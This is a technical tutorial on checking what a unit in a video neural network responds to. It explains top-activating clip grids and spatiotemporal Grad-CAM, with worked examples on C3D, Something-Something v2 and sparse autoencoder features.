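# Top-activating clip grids and spatiotemporal Grad-CAM for checking what a unit in a video model responds to

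## What a unit in a video model is and what the two checks ask of it

A video model is a neural network that takes a short run of video frames and outputs the name of an action, a caption, or a list of numbers that summarises the scene for another program. To produce that output, the network computes millions of intermediate numbers. Training adjusts the network to improve its outputs, but nobody decides what any intermediate number should stand for. To find out what the network has learned, researchers pick one of these numbers, called a unit (or neuron), and try to work out what it responds to.

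Two checks are common, and both use clips, which are runs of frames of fixed length, often 16, that enter the model as a single input. To make a clip grid, a researcher runs a large collection of clips through the model, ranks them by how strongly each one drives the unit, and shows the highest few side by side. To use spatiotemporal Grad-CAM, the researcher computes a heat map for one clip that shows where in the picture, and when in the clip, the response arises. The map relies on gradients, the rates at which an output changes when an intermediate value changes slightly.

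### From frames to an activation map

Many video models are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer has a set of small filters, each a block of weights that slides across the input. At every position the layer multiplies the input values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, so the result is high where the input resembles the pattern in the weights. An image filter has a height and a width. A 3D filter also spans several frames and slides along the time axis as well. For filter $k$ with weights $w_k$ and bias $b_k$, applied to an input $X$ with channels $c$, the output at time $t$, height $y$ and width $x$ is

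$$A_k(t,y,x) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j,l} w_k(c,i,j,l)\, X_c(t+i,\,y+j,\,x+l).$$

The activation map of channel $k$ is the full set of values $A_k$ for one clip, and each position in the map is a cell.

Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) explained in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* that a 2D filter applied to a stack of frames produces a single flat image, which loses the time axis after one layer, while a 3D filter produces another volume that keeps it. They compared networks whose filters spanned one, three, five or seven frames and whose weight counts differed by less than 0.3%. The one-frame network was clearly the worst at recognising actions.

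Their main network, C3D, takes 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels. Pooling layers between the convolutions shrink the map by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The first pooling layer halves height and width, and the next three halve height, width and time. By the last convolutional layer, conv5b, the 16 frames have become 2 time steps and the 112 × 112 pixels have become 7 × 7 cells. The layer has 512 channels, so a clip yields 512 activation maps, one per unit, each with 98 numbers. Each cell corresponds to a block of 8 frames and 16 × 16 pixels.

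The cell's receptive field, meaning all the pixels and frames that can affect it, is far larger than that block because every layer's filters take input from neighbouring positions. Calculated from C3D's filter and pooling sizes, the receptive field at conv5b is 134 × 134 pixels and 68 frames, which is more than the clip contains. A cell in the middle of the map can depend on any pixel in any frame, and a corner cell can depend on everything except the far side of the picture. High activation in the upper left therefore does not prove that its cause was there.

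Transformers have since displaced convolutional networks in much of this research, as Karim and Wildes's survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes. A transformer has no sliding filters beyond its first step. *ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) cuts the clip into small non-overlapping space-time blocks ("tubelets") and turns each into a vector, or token. Successive layers then update every token with a weighted mixture of the others, which is called self-attention. *VideoMAE* (2022) uses blocks of 2 frames by 16 × 16 pixels, and *Scaling 4D Representations* (2024) gives the same block size for V-JEPA, a later video transformer, with 16 input frames of 224 × 224 pixels. That makes 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 tokens. A hidden neuron has one value at each token, and arranging those values by the tokens' original positions gives an activation map of 8 × 14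 × 14 cells, much like a convolutional one. *CrossVideoMAE* (2025) lists its features in this layout. Some transformers add a classification token that has no position in the clip, so a unit read from that token alone has a single value and no activation map.

Arnab and colleagues pointed out that a convolutional network's receptive field grows layer by layer, whereas full self-attention connects all pairs of tokens from the first layer on. They also built variants that need less computation, including one whose initial stage mixes only tokens from the same time step. If each token comes from a single frame, a unit in that stage cannot respond to motion, whatever its top clips look like. It therefore helps to know the architecture before looking at clip grids or Grad-CAM maps.

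### Channels, neurons and SAE features

A convolutional channel whose activation map has 98 cells counts as one unit because the same filter weights produce every cell. To rank clips, a researcher has to reduce the map to one number per clip, called the unit score, which is usually the maximum or mean over all cells.

The unit may also be a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the original network's activations. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) restates a common explanation of why single neurons are hard to interpret: networks represent more features than they have neurons, so individual neurons become polysemantic, responding strongly to several unrelated things. An SAE is meant to separate these. It takes a layer's activation vector, re-expresses it as a much longer vector with few active entries, and rebuilds the original from that. Training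 penalises both poor reconstruction and too much activity in the long vector. Each entry of that vector is a feature, and a researcher can rank clips by it or compute a heat map for it just as for a neuron. The SAEs that Joseph and colleagues released expand 768 dimensions to 49,152 features.

Naming an SAE feature at a glance is no safer than naming a neuron that way. Joseph and colleagues found that their SAEs for CLIP, an image model, had more than 500 active features per image patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token for SAEs on the small language model GPT-2. Polysemantic features remained even when they capped the number at 64 or 128. Their toolkit also supports the video models ViViT and V-JEPA, though they described this kind of interpretability work on video as still limited.

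### Two datasets

A clip grid can only show what the clip collection contains, so the choice of dataset matters a lot. Two datasets come up often.

*The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) introduced what is now called Kinetics-400, a set of 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video, covering 400 classes of human action. Larger editions followed, and *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) describes one with 700 classes. The scene or the objects often reveal the action. In *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning*, Mahdisoltani, Fleet and colleagues (2018) classed Kinetics as coarse-grained and observed that in extreme cases a glimpse is enough, as when a green field implies soccer.

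The way Kay and colleagues collected the clips probably adds to this. They ran image classifiers over individual frames of candidate videos and cut ten-second clips around the strongest responses, then had human workers confirm the action. Actions that can't be recognized in any still frame were unlikely to reach the workers. There are exceptions, such as headbanging, which Kay and colleagues say a single image may not be enough to identify.

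The Something-Something dataset takes the opposite approach. For *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (2017), Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues wrote 174 caption templates, such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", and paid people online to film themselves acting them out with objects of their choice. Since the label names no object, recognising the object does little to help predict the label. The first edition had 108,499 videos of two to six seconds. The second, Something-Something v2, has 220,847 videos and uses the same templates.

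Mahdisoltani and colleagues tested how well a classifier can label this dataset's videos from still frames. A classifier using only the middle frame of each video reached 13.3% accuracy. Averaging its predictions over 48 frames gave 17.6%, and feeding the same kind of frame features in order to a recurrent network, which can use their sequence, gave 31.7%. So order matters a lot, but the dataset still contains static cues, which are properties visible in a single frame, because 13.3% is more than twenty times the accuracy of guessing uniformly among the 174 labels.

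Those accuracies are now out of date. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports 77.3% for the model introduced in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which was trained on over a million hours of video. Training on video has remained an advantage, however. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) reports that V-JEPA scored more than 21 points higher than large image-trained models on Something-Something v2.

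### Where the checks came from

Both checks began with still images. *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?* (Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues, 2018) describes ranking a large set of images by a unit's activation as a straightforward approach, with examples going back to 2013. Heat maps of the kind discussed here go back to class activation mapping (CAM), which Bolei Zhou and colleagues published in 2016. CAM adds up the last layer's activation maps, each weighted by its importance to a chosen class in the final classifier. Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced later that year, gets the weights from gradients instead, so it works with a wider range of networks.

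Researchers applied ranking to video early on. In an appendix to the C3D work, Tran and colleagues took 20,000 random clips from UCF101, an older action dataset, grouped those that strongly activated the same channel, and projected the activations back into pixels. From looking at the pictures, they described channels in an early layer as detecting moving edges and blobs, and channels in conv5b as detecting things like moving circular objects or "biking-like motions".

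In 2017 a blog post from the company behind Something-Something, *Visual explanation for video recognition*, applied Grad-CAM to a 3D network trained on 40 of the dataset's classes. The network kept all 16 time steps up to its last convolutional layer, so the heat map could change from frame to frame. From fourteen example clips, the post concluded that the model had, in most cases, learned to follow the object of interest. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) applied Grad-CAM and a modified version of it to C3D. In 2018 Mahdisoltani and colleagues made a separate map for each word of a generated caption. For "up" in "Pretending to pick mouse up", the map highlighted the hand's motion at the beginning and end of the video.

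These early video maps explained a class score or a word, never a hidden unit. Applying Grad-CAM to a hidden unit means replacing the class score with the unit's own score. Feichtenhofer and colleagues did study hidden units, but they used artificial inputs optimised to excite each one, because they thought any particular set of real samples would bias the result.

### A hand pushing a cup

The clip grid gives evidence about which clips excite the unit, and the heat map gives evidence about which part of a given clip accounts for the response. These are easy to confuse, and a constructed case shows the problem this causes.

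Suppose a researcher ranks clips from Something-Something v2 by how strongly they activate one conv5b channel of a network like C3D, and the top nine all show a hand pushing a cup from left to right across a table. Any of the following would produce the same grid as a channel that responds to "hand pushing a cup," the obvious label.

| What the unit might respond to | Where a correct heat map would be bright | Another clip that should score high |
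|---|---|---|
| A hand | The hand, whenever it is visible | A hand waving in front of a wall |
| A cup | The cup, including before the push | A cup standing alone on a shelf |
| A table | The table top, throughout | An empty table |
| Contact | Where the fingers meet the cup | A hand resting on a book |
| Rightward motion | The moving hand and cup, during the push | A ball rolling to the right |

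The grid cannot show which of these properties the unit responds to, because they occur together in the clips. Such overlap is to be expected in this dataset, since the videos show people handling things, and Goyal and colleagues list both cups and tables among the fifteen most common objects in the first edition. Only 1,133 people filmed that edition, averaging about 96 videos each, so a set of top clips could even all show the same contributor's kitchen.

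A heat map that is bright over the hand and cup during the push makes the table an unlikely explanation, provided the map is accurate, which itself needs testing. The other four explanations remain possible, because the hand, the cup, the point of contact and the motion occupy nearly the same pixels at the same moments. A conv5b map has only 49 cells to cover the picture and two time steps to cover the clip, so the fingers and cup handle can easily fall in the same cell. A sharper map might show whether the response starts before the push does, but it would still describe only this clip, which contains no ball and so can't show whether the unit would respond to a rolling one.

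The unit might also respond only to a hand and a cup together, or to either one alone. If it is polysemantic, it might respond almost as strongly to something unrelated that happened to rank tenth.

Clips that have some of these properties but not others would help, and Something-Something v2 includes such clips. One video that Mahdisoltani and colleagues show is captioned "Touching (without moving) the head of a toy". A unit that responds to hands or contact should score high on it, while a unit that responds to cups or rightward motion should not.

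## Collecting a unit's highest-activating clips

A single pass over a video collection is enough to build clip grids for every unit in a layer. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Choose a corpus (a collection of videos) that the model did not train on.
2. Cut each video into windows of the length the model expects. Each window is one clip.
3. Run the model on every window and read off the activation maps of the chosen layer.
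4. Reduce each activation map to a unit score, and note the cell where the map peaks.
5. For each unit, keep a running list of the *k* highest-scoring windows, recording the video, start frame, score and peak cell. A new window enters the list if it beats the lowest score there, and the lowest entry drops out.
6. Allow each source video only one place in the list, for its best window.
7. Fetch the listed windows from the original videos and draw the grid.

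Most model code returns only the final output, so step 3 needs a hook, a small function that copies out a layer's values each time the model computes that layer. The Prisma toolkit of Joseph and colleagues provides a single interface for hooks in vision transformers, so a researcher can reuse the same collecting code on different models. Unlike reading the activations, the other steps all involve choices that can change which clips end up in the grid.

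### What the search costs

Suppose the corpus has 10,000 ten-second videos at 25 frames a second, so that each has 250 frames. If a 16-frame window starts every 8 frames, one video yields

$$\left\lfloor \frac{250-16}{8} \right\rfloor + 1 = 30$$

windows, and the corpus yields 300,000. In C3D's conv5b layer each window produces 512 maps of 2 × 7 × 7 cells, or 50,176 values. Saving everything would take about 15 billion values, or 30 GB at two bytes each.

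Activations from transformer layers take more storage. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) uses a VideoMAE model with 768 values at each of 1,568 positions. Storing one layer's activations for the same 300,000 windows would take about 720 GB. The documentation for OSU NLP Group's *Package saev*, a tool for training SAEs on image transformers, gives 723 GB for one layer over ImageNet's 1.2 million still images, at four bytes per value. At that size, reading the files back from disk often takes longer than training the SAE.

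Keeping a running list of each channel's top *k* clips takes little storage. With *k* = 100, the lists for all 512 channels hold 51,200 entries, which fit in about a megabyte. The lists also need few updates. If the videos arrive in random order and only the highest-activating window from each video is considered, a list of 100 changes about 100 × (1 + ln 100) ≈ 560 times over 10,000 videos.

A useful middle option is to discard the maps but save the unit score of every window, which comes to 154 million numbers, or about 300 MB. The researcher can then retrieve clips from the middle of the ranking, or plot the whole distribution of scores, without running the model again. Saving two kinds of score only doubles the size.

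### Scoring by maximum or by mean

The choice of unit score can reverse the ranking. Suppose three clips produce these maps in one conv5b channel, which has two time steps of 49 cells each:

| Activation map | Maximum | Mean | Maximum over space, then mean over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell at 9, the other 97 at 0 | 9 | 0.09 | 4.5 |
| All 98 cells at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One cell at 5 in each time step, the other 96 at 0 | 5 | 0.10 | 5 |

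The first clip ranks first by a wide margin when clips are sorted by maximum activation, but last when they are sorted by mean. A map with only one active cell would need a value above 98 in that cell to have a higher mean than the uniform map.

The maximum therefore suits brief events, such as fingers touching a cup, and the mean suits responses that last through the clip and cover much of the picture, such as a response to a panning camera. But the mean gives low scores to small things as well as short ones. A ball that rolls in view for the whole clip may occupy one cell at a time, like the third map, and score poorly for that reason alone. Taking the maximum over space at each time step and then averaging over time avoids this problem, and it is the only one of the three scores that ranks the third clip first.

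Ranking clips by maximum activation can put a clip at the top because of a single odd cell in the activation map, perhaps at the edge of the frame, where the filters extend past the border. Ranking by mean activation can favor busy scenes that activate the unit only weakly throughout the clip.

Published methods differ in how they reduce a unit's activations to a single score. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a method for naming neurons in image models, averages a convolutional neuron's map over space. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), another neuron-naming method, also pools each map into one number. The saev tool finds the individual patches that activate a feature most and then fetches the images they came from, which amounts to ranking images by maximum activation. Dokme and Vishwanath do not state in their main text how they turn a feature's activations across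 a clip into a score for ranking.

The choice between averaging a feature's values over time and taking their maximum matters because one study found that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features flicker. In DINOv2, an image model run frame by frame, the average correlation between a feature's values in consecutive frames was 0.435 before the SAE and 0.277 after it. The SAE keeps only the 64 strongest features at each position, so a small change in the picture can push a feature out of that group. In the study's example, a feature for a hand pushing an object fires in frame 3, vanishes in frame 4 and returns in frame 6. Averaging over time would lower the clip's score because of such gaps. Taking the maximum avoids this, but which frame has the peak may partly depend on which other features were strong at that moment.

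All of these scores measure how strongly a unit activates, not how much that activation matters to the model's answer. The software package *zennit crp* can also rank examples by relevance, an estimate of how much the unit contributed to a particular prediction. In one of its illustrations, ranking by activation suggests that a filter encodes white strokes, while ranking by relevance suggests that the model uses it to find white written characters. Activation is the natural choice for a first look at what excites a unit, as long as readers don't take the grid to show what the model uses the unit for.

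### Which videos to search

*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) gives an example of how the test set can make top-activating images misleading. One neuron in its network responds to human bodies, and the images that activate it most are all black and white because the whole test set was. Someone who saw only those images might wrongly conclude that the neuron responds to old photographs.

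The effect can be large even between ordinary datasets. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) used Network Dissection, which labels a neuron by comparing its activation maps with regions that people have outlined and named in a set of images. Switching the image set from ADE20k to Pascal gave very different labels for 69 of 123 neurons. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both labels, so most of the changes don't seem to come from polysemantic neurons, which have several triggers and could match a different one in each set. Some of the disagreement may arise because the two sets label different lists of objects, which wouldn't affect a clip grid. The rest suggests that what a grid shows could also depend on the dataset.

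The corpus needs to be varied as well as large. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) points out that it is hard to tell from selected samples whether a neuron recognises planes or planes in the sky. If every plane in the corpus is in the sky, distinguishing the two requires a few clips of planes elsewhere, such as parked in a hangar, rather than more clips of the same kind. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) notes that the diversity of the examples limits every method that works from a dataset.

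Training videos are best avoided because the model's weights were fitted to them. A classifier may have learned peculiarities of particular training clips, so its units can seem to match the action classes better on those clips than on new ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues still illustrate neurons with images from the model's own training set, whereas *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) uses the validation split, which a dataset's makers set aside for checking a model. A validation split contains new clips but usually has the same recurring patterns as the training data, so it doesn't help with the planes.

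For large recent models, it may be impossible to be certain of following the rule. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the training set of DINOv3, one of the image models they studied, is not public, so an outsider cannot check it for overlap. A researcher can run the search on two very different corpora, such as Something-Something v2 and Kinetics, and trust a description more if it fits both grids. If the grids disagree, at least one of them reflects the corpus.

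### Frame rate and window boundaries

Sixteen consecutive frames at 25 frames a second last 0.64 seconds, which is between a tenth and a third of a Something-Something video. Many video models take every second or every fourth frame, so 16 frames cover more time. The search has to use the same frame spacing as the model's training. If the model learned from every fourth frame and the researcher supplies consecutive ones, everything appears to move at a quarter of its normal speed, and a unit that responds to fast motion may appear inactive.

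Mixed frame rates cause a less obvious error. Sixteen consecutive frames from a 60 fps video cover only 0.27 seconds, so motion looks slow in them. The grid for a unit that responds most to slow motion could therefore fill with 60 fps videos. Since sports and game footage often uses high frame rates, the researcher might name the unit after a sport. Resampling every video to the same frame rate before cutting it into clips removes this problem.

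Windows can also cut an action in two. If 16-frame windows start every *s* frames, an event away from the ends of the video is certain to fall whole inside one of them only if it lasts no more than

$$16 - s + 1$$

frames. For *s* = 8 the limit is 9 frames, about a third of a second. For windows that do not overlap at all, it is a single frame. Starting a window every 4 frames raises the limit to 13 frames but nearly doubles the work, to 59 windows per video.

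If a unit responds to the moment when fingers touch a cup and then push it, and the windows split that moment, the highest-scoring windows may begin with the cup already moving. The researcher would then have no reason to suspect that contact matters. For a single unit, the researcher can address this with little compute by rerunning the 100 videos in its list with a window starting at every frame. This takes 235 windows per video, or 23,500 in total, about 8% of the number in the first pass. The rerun centres the clips better, but it can't recover a video that the first pass ranked too low to make the list.

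Cuts in web videos can also mislead the researcher. Every pixel can change at once at a hard cut, so a unit that responds to change may score higher there than on any real movement. If the top clips for a supposed motion unit often jump between scenes, the researcher should run a shot detector over the corpus, drop the windows that span a cut, and rebuild the grid.

In the example above, the last two frames of each video belong to no window, which does little harm. Padding a short final window with black or repeated frames is worse because the scene suddenly vanishes or freezes, and some units may respond to that.

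### Near-duplicates

Neighbouring windows in the example share half their frames, so a video that strongly activates a unit will usually do so in several consecutive windows. Unless a rule prevents it, all nine clips in a grid can come from one video. Those clips will look alike anyway, so their similarity doesn't show what the unit responds to.

It is better to apply the rule before building the list, by finding the highest-activating window in each video and considering only that one for the top 100. The list then always holds 100 different videos. Collecting the top 100 windows first and removing repeats afterwards can leave very few videos, since 100 windows may come from as few as four videos with 30 windows each. The saev tool, which works on images, removes repeats afterwards. It records the top 128 patches for each feature and then saves the unique images among them, so a feature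 that responds to, say, large areas of sky may end up with only a few images.

Even with one window per video, the clips may not be independent. Two people may upload the same broadcast, and one Something-Something contributor may have filmed a dozen videos on the same table with the same cup. If the dataset records who made each video, the researcher can allow only one clip per person. Otherwise, the researcher can use a second model to compute an embedding of each candidate clip and skip any clip whose embedding nearly matches that of a clip already selected.

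This last filter can hide what a unit responds to if it is applied too strictly. If a unit responds to a television channel's logo, near-identical broadcasts from that channel are the evidence for it, and a filter that keeps only one of them will replace the rest with more varied clips that activate the unit less. Reporting how many clips the filter removed for each unit helps readers notice when this has happened.

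### Negative activations

Many networks, including C3D, pass each convolution's output through a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero. Units in these networks have no negative activations after the rectifier, so looking only at the highest-activating clips leaves none out. Ranking clips from the lowest activation up is useless for these units because many clips may tie at zero.

Other units can take large negative values, and a strongly negative value may affect later layers as much as a positive one. For example, a unit's activation might go up for rightward motion and down for leftward motion. The usual grid would show only the rightward clips, but a second grid, drawn from a separate list of the lowest-scoring clips, would show the leftward ones. Ranking by absolute value instead would mix the two kinds of clip and make the unit look polysemantic.

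Averaging a unit's activation map can hide strong responses, because positive and negative values cancel. A map with half its cells at 5 and half at −5 has a mean of 0, the same as a map that is 0 everywhere. For units that can take negative values, it is safer to record the highest and lowest cells.

### Laying out the grid

A grid of still frames doesn't show motion. The middle frame of a clip looks the same whether a cup is sliding left or right. To show the motion, Feichtenhofer and colleagues embedded videos in their paper that play when clicked, and put colour-coded maps of the motion beside the ordinary frames. In print, a strip of four or five frames per clip is a fair substitute for video. Clips that loop should pause before they restart, or the jump back to the beginning may look like part of the action.

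Playing clips can also mislead viewers, who tend to notice whatever moves. Dokme and Vishwanath show a feature they call action-correlated, which fires on videos of someone pushing an object off a table. The feature comes from their SAE on DINOv2, and both the SAE and DINOv2 process each frame separately, so it must be responding to something in the individual frames, such as the shape of the hand, and not to movement. Showing a strip of stills with each moving clip lets viewers check whether the stills alone would explain why the unit responds to it.

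Marking the peak helps viewers look in the right place, but the mark should be no finer than the feature map's resolution. For conv5b, that means a box of 16 × 16 pixels shown for eight frames. The grid should display the frames exactly as the model received them. If the model received only the centre of the picture but the grid shows the full width, viewers may attribute the unit's response to something that wasn't in the input.

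Some displays also crop each clip to the peak cell's receptive field. This is very useful in early layers, where receptive fields are small. By the same calculation as for conv5b, one cell in C3D's second convolutional layer depends on only 8 × 8 pixels over 5 frames. In conv3b, the receptive field is 26 × 26 pixels over 14 frames, which is still only about 5% of each frame's area. At conv5b, the receptive field exceeds the clip, so there is almost nothing to crop. Cropping makes sense only when clips are ranked by maximum activation, since a mean depends on every cell in the map.

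Masking everything outside the active region is riskier than outlining that region, because it hides what else might explain the response. *NeuronEye* (2026), which studies sparse features in models that answer questions about images, shows the patches that most activate each feature and blanks out the rest of the picture. The patches look localised and coherent, but any picture would look localised with the rest removed, and with full self-attention the blanked-out area may have contributed to the response.

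How many clips to show depends on what the viewer needs to rule out. Zaigrajew and colleagues print three images per neuron, and a forum post introducing *a suite of vision sparse autoencoders* uses nine. Suppose a polysemantic unit has two triggers, and one accounts for a tenth of its high-scoring clips, scattered at random through the ranking. Three clips would miss that trigger 73% of the time, nine clips 39%, and 25 clips 7%. A five-by-five grid is still easy to read, so there is little reason to stop at nine.

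Printing the unit's score under each clip is easy and can change how a reader interprets the grid. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) plotted the scores of the 400 highest-ranked images for each of several neurons in an image network. Some neurons stayed active for nearly all the images, while the scores of others fell steeply after the first few. If the first clip in a 25-clip grid scores 9 and the second scores 3, only the first activates the unit strongly, and the other 24 just fill the grid. This happens often with SAE features, because some of them fire on only two images in the whole dataset, as the OSU NLP Group warns.

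Two more grids belong beside the top-activating grid, with the same layout and the same limit of one clip per video. The first contains random clips from the corpus. Random clips from Something-Something v2 will mostly show hands and household objects, so hands in the top-activating grid are weak evidence that the unit responds to hands. A random grid would also have shown immediately that the test set was black and white.

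The second contains clips from the middle of the unit's range, such as those scoring closest to half the maximum. The median score is a poor guide because it is zero for a unit that is usually inactive. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) shows images at several activation levels for each feature, and *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* does the same for neurons. If the mid-range clips share the property the researcher saw in the top clips, they support the description, but if they show something else, it was probably too narrow.

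*Contrastive Semantic Projection* pairs each top image with another of similar content that activates the neuron only weakly, a comparison that seems especially promising for video. For example, a clip of a hand pushing a cup to the right might be paired with one of a hand pushing a cup to the left. That pair would suggest that the unit responds to direction far more clearly than another 20 clips of rightward pushes. The paper describes the second image as lacking the feature the neuron responds to. This is true almost by definition, but the two images will usually differ in other ways too, so several pairs are needed before the common difference stands out.

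The last choice is which units to display. The OSU NLP Group advises looking for SAE features that fire strongly and fairly rarely, and its tool can filter out the others. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) compares top images for ordinary neurons, which look polysemantic, with those for SAE features that capture things like blond hair or a watery background. These are reasonable ways to find interesting features, but they reveal little about typical ones. A random sample of units, with a count of those that never fire, better describes a whole layer.

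## Computing Grad-CAM for one unit over space and time

A 16-frame clip at C3D's resolution has about 200,000 pixels, and the unit may respond to a small patch of them for a fraction of a second. Spatiotemporal Grad-CAM helps locate that patch by combining a layer's activation maps into one heat map. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in its predecessor, CAM.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

CAM works on image networks that end in two particular steps. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling reduces each channel's activation map to its mean. A linear layer then multiplies the means by a set of weights for each class and adds up the products. If each map has $N$ cells, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$, the class score is

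$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y,x} A_k(y,x).$$

Both steps are sums, so their order doesn't matter. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, swapped them. Adding over the channels first leaves one number per cell:

$$M_c(y,x) = \sum_k w_k^c\, A_k(y,x).$$

This is the CAM, and each value is proportional to that cell's contribution to the class score. Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling as a plain sum and set the bias to zero, so the values in their map add up to exactly the class score. Enlarging the map to the size of the picture gives the heat map.

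Many networks don't end this way. C3D, for example, has several fully connected layers after conv5b. Zhou and colleagues removed the extra layers from such networks and retrained them, which in most cases reduced classification performance by 1–2%. But the retrained network is a different model, so this doesn't help a researcher who wants to understand the original.

Grad-CAM needs no retraining, because its weights come from gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues took the gradient of the class score with respect to each cell of channel $k$, $\partial S_c/\partial A_k(y,x)$, and used the average over all the cells as the channel's weight:

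$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y,x}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(y,x)}, \qquad L(y,x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k(y,x)\Big).$$

Here ReLU is the rectifier. If the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, every gradient equals $w_k^c/N$. The Grad-CAM map is then the CAM map divided by $N$, with negative cells set to zero.

$S_c$ is the score before softmax, the step that turns class scores into probabilities. A class's probability can rise just because another class's score has fallen, so a gradient taken after softmax would mix in evidence about the other classes.

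### Two ways to average over a clip

In a video network the activation maps have a time axis, and there are two reasonable ways to average the gradients. Let the map have $T$ time steps of $H \times W$ cells, so that $N = THW$, and write $S$ for whatever score the researcher wants to explain. Joint averaging gives each channel one weight for the whole clip:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{THW}\sum_{t,y,x}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(t,y,x)}.$$

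Frame-by-frame averaging gives each channel a separate weight at every time step:

$$\alpha_k(t) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{y,x}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(t,y,x)}.$$

The remaining steps are the same under both rules. At each cell, Grad-CAM multiplies every channel's activation by its weight, adds up the products, and sets negative totals to zero. It then enlarges the resulting map to the size of the clip.

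"Frame" here means a time step of the activation map, which may cover several frames of video, as in conv5b.

*Interpreting video features* (Mänttäri, Broomé et al., 2020) averages gradients frame by frame when comparing two kinds of video network on Something-Something v2. *Saliency Tubes* (Stergiou, Kapidis et al., 2019) extends CAM to 3D networks with one weight per channel for the whole clip, as in joint averaging, and drops channels whose weight falls below a threshold.

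Researchers who use an existing tool may not know how it averages gradients. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmaction.utils.gradcam_utils*, part of the video library MMAction2, averages them frame by frame. It moves the time axis ahead of the channel axis, then takes the mean over height and width only. After the ReLU, it enlarges the map by linear interpolation in height, width and time.

The code then rescales the map so that the lowest value in the clip becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Brightness is therefore comparable between frames of the same clip but not between clips, since a clip that barely activates the unit can look as bright as one that activates it strongly. A map with the same positive value in every cell has no range to stretch, so it comes out blank or as magnified rounding error. The values from before rescaling are worth saving.

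### Replacing the class score with a unit score

Selvaraju and colleagues noted that the score can be any differentiable activation in the network, so Grad-CAM can be computed for a hidden unit. In the OpenMMLab code, the main change is replacing the line that selects a class score with one that computes the unit's score.

The researcher also has to choose how to reduce the unit's activation map to one score, which affects the gradients. At the unit's own layer, the gradient of the maximum is 1 in the peak cell and 0 elsewhere, while the gradient of the mean is $1/N$ in each of the $N$ cells. The safest choice is the score used to rank the clips for the grid, so that the heat map explains the same score that selected the clip.

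The activation maps also have to come from the unit's own layer or an earlier one, since later layers can't affect the unit. In a transformer, each hidden dimension's activation map is used in place of a channel's activation map. If the unit belongs to the classification token in the last layer, the other tokens at that layer don't affect it, so their gradients are zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. The researcher therefore has to take the activation maps from before the last self-attention step.

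### At the unit's own layer

Computing the Grad-CAM map at the layer that contains the unit adds nothing, because the score depends only on the unit's own activation map $A_u$. Every other channel has a gradient of zero and drops out of the sum.

The unit's own gradients add up to 1, whether the score is the maximum, the mean, or the maximum over space averaged over time. For the maximum, one cell has gradient 1. For the mean, $N$ cells have gradient $1/N$. For the third score, one cell in each of the $T$ time steps has gradient $1/T$. In all three cases joint averaging gives

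$$\alpha_u = \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L(t,y,x) = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(A_u(t,y,x)\big).$$

Rescaling removes the factor $1/N$, so the heat map is the positive part of the unit's activation map. A researcher can draw this map without computing a gradient. Stergiou and colleagues describe doing this for single features by enlarging one activation map.

With frame-by-frame averaging, the mean score still gives the same map, but the maximum does not. Only the time step that contains the peak cell has a nonzero gradient, so its weight is $1/HW$ and every other time step has weight zero. For example, if a conv5b unit reaches 5 in the first half of a clip and 6 in the second, joint averaging shows both responses, at 5/98 and 6/98. Frame-by-frame averaging shows only the second, at 6/49. A viewer would conclude that the unit was inactive in the first half, although it was almost as active then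 as in the second.

Something similar happens at the layer that an SAE reads. An SAE computes a feature's initial value in each cell by multiplying the layer's activations there by a fixed set of weights $v_k$ and adding a bias $b$. If the score is the feature's maximum, only the peak cell has nonzero gradients, and they equal these weights. Joint averaging divides them by $N$ and applies them to every cell:

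$$\sum_k \frac{v_k}{N}\,A_k(t,y,x) = \frac{z(t,y,x)-b}{N},$$

where $z$ is the feature's initial value in that cell. The result is the feature's own map again, shifted by the bias. SAE biases are often negative, to keep weak features off, so the shift can light up cells where the feature was inactive. Plotting the feature's activations directly avoids this.

### A linear unit after average pooling

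Grad-CAM gives an exact breakdown for a unit that computes a weighted sum of the pooled channels. Class scores in many networks are of this kind, and so is each number in an embedding that comes from a linear layer after pooling. Such a unit's value is

$$u = b + \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,y,x} A_k(t,y,x).$$

The gradient with respect to any cell of channel $k$ is $w_k/N$. Since it is the same in every cell, joint and frame-by-frame averaging give the same weight. Before clipping, the map is

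$$L(t,y,x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k w_k A_k(t,y,x),$$

and adding it up over all cells gives

$$\sum_{t,y,x} L(t,y,x) = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,y,x}A_k(t,y,x) = u - b.$$

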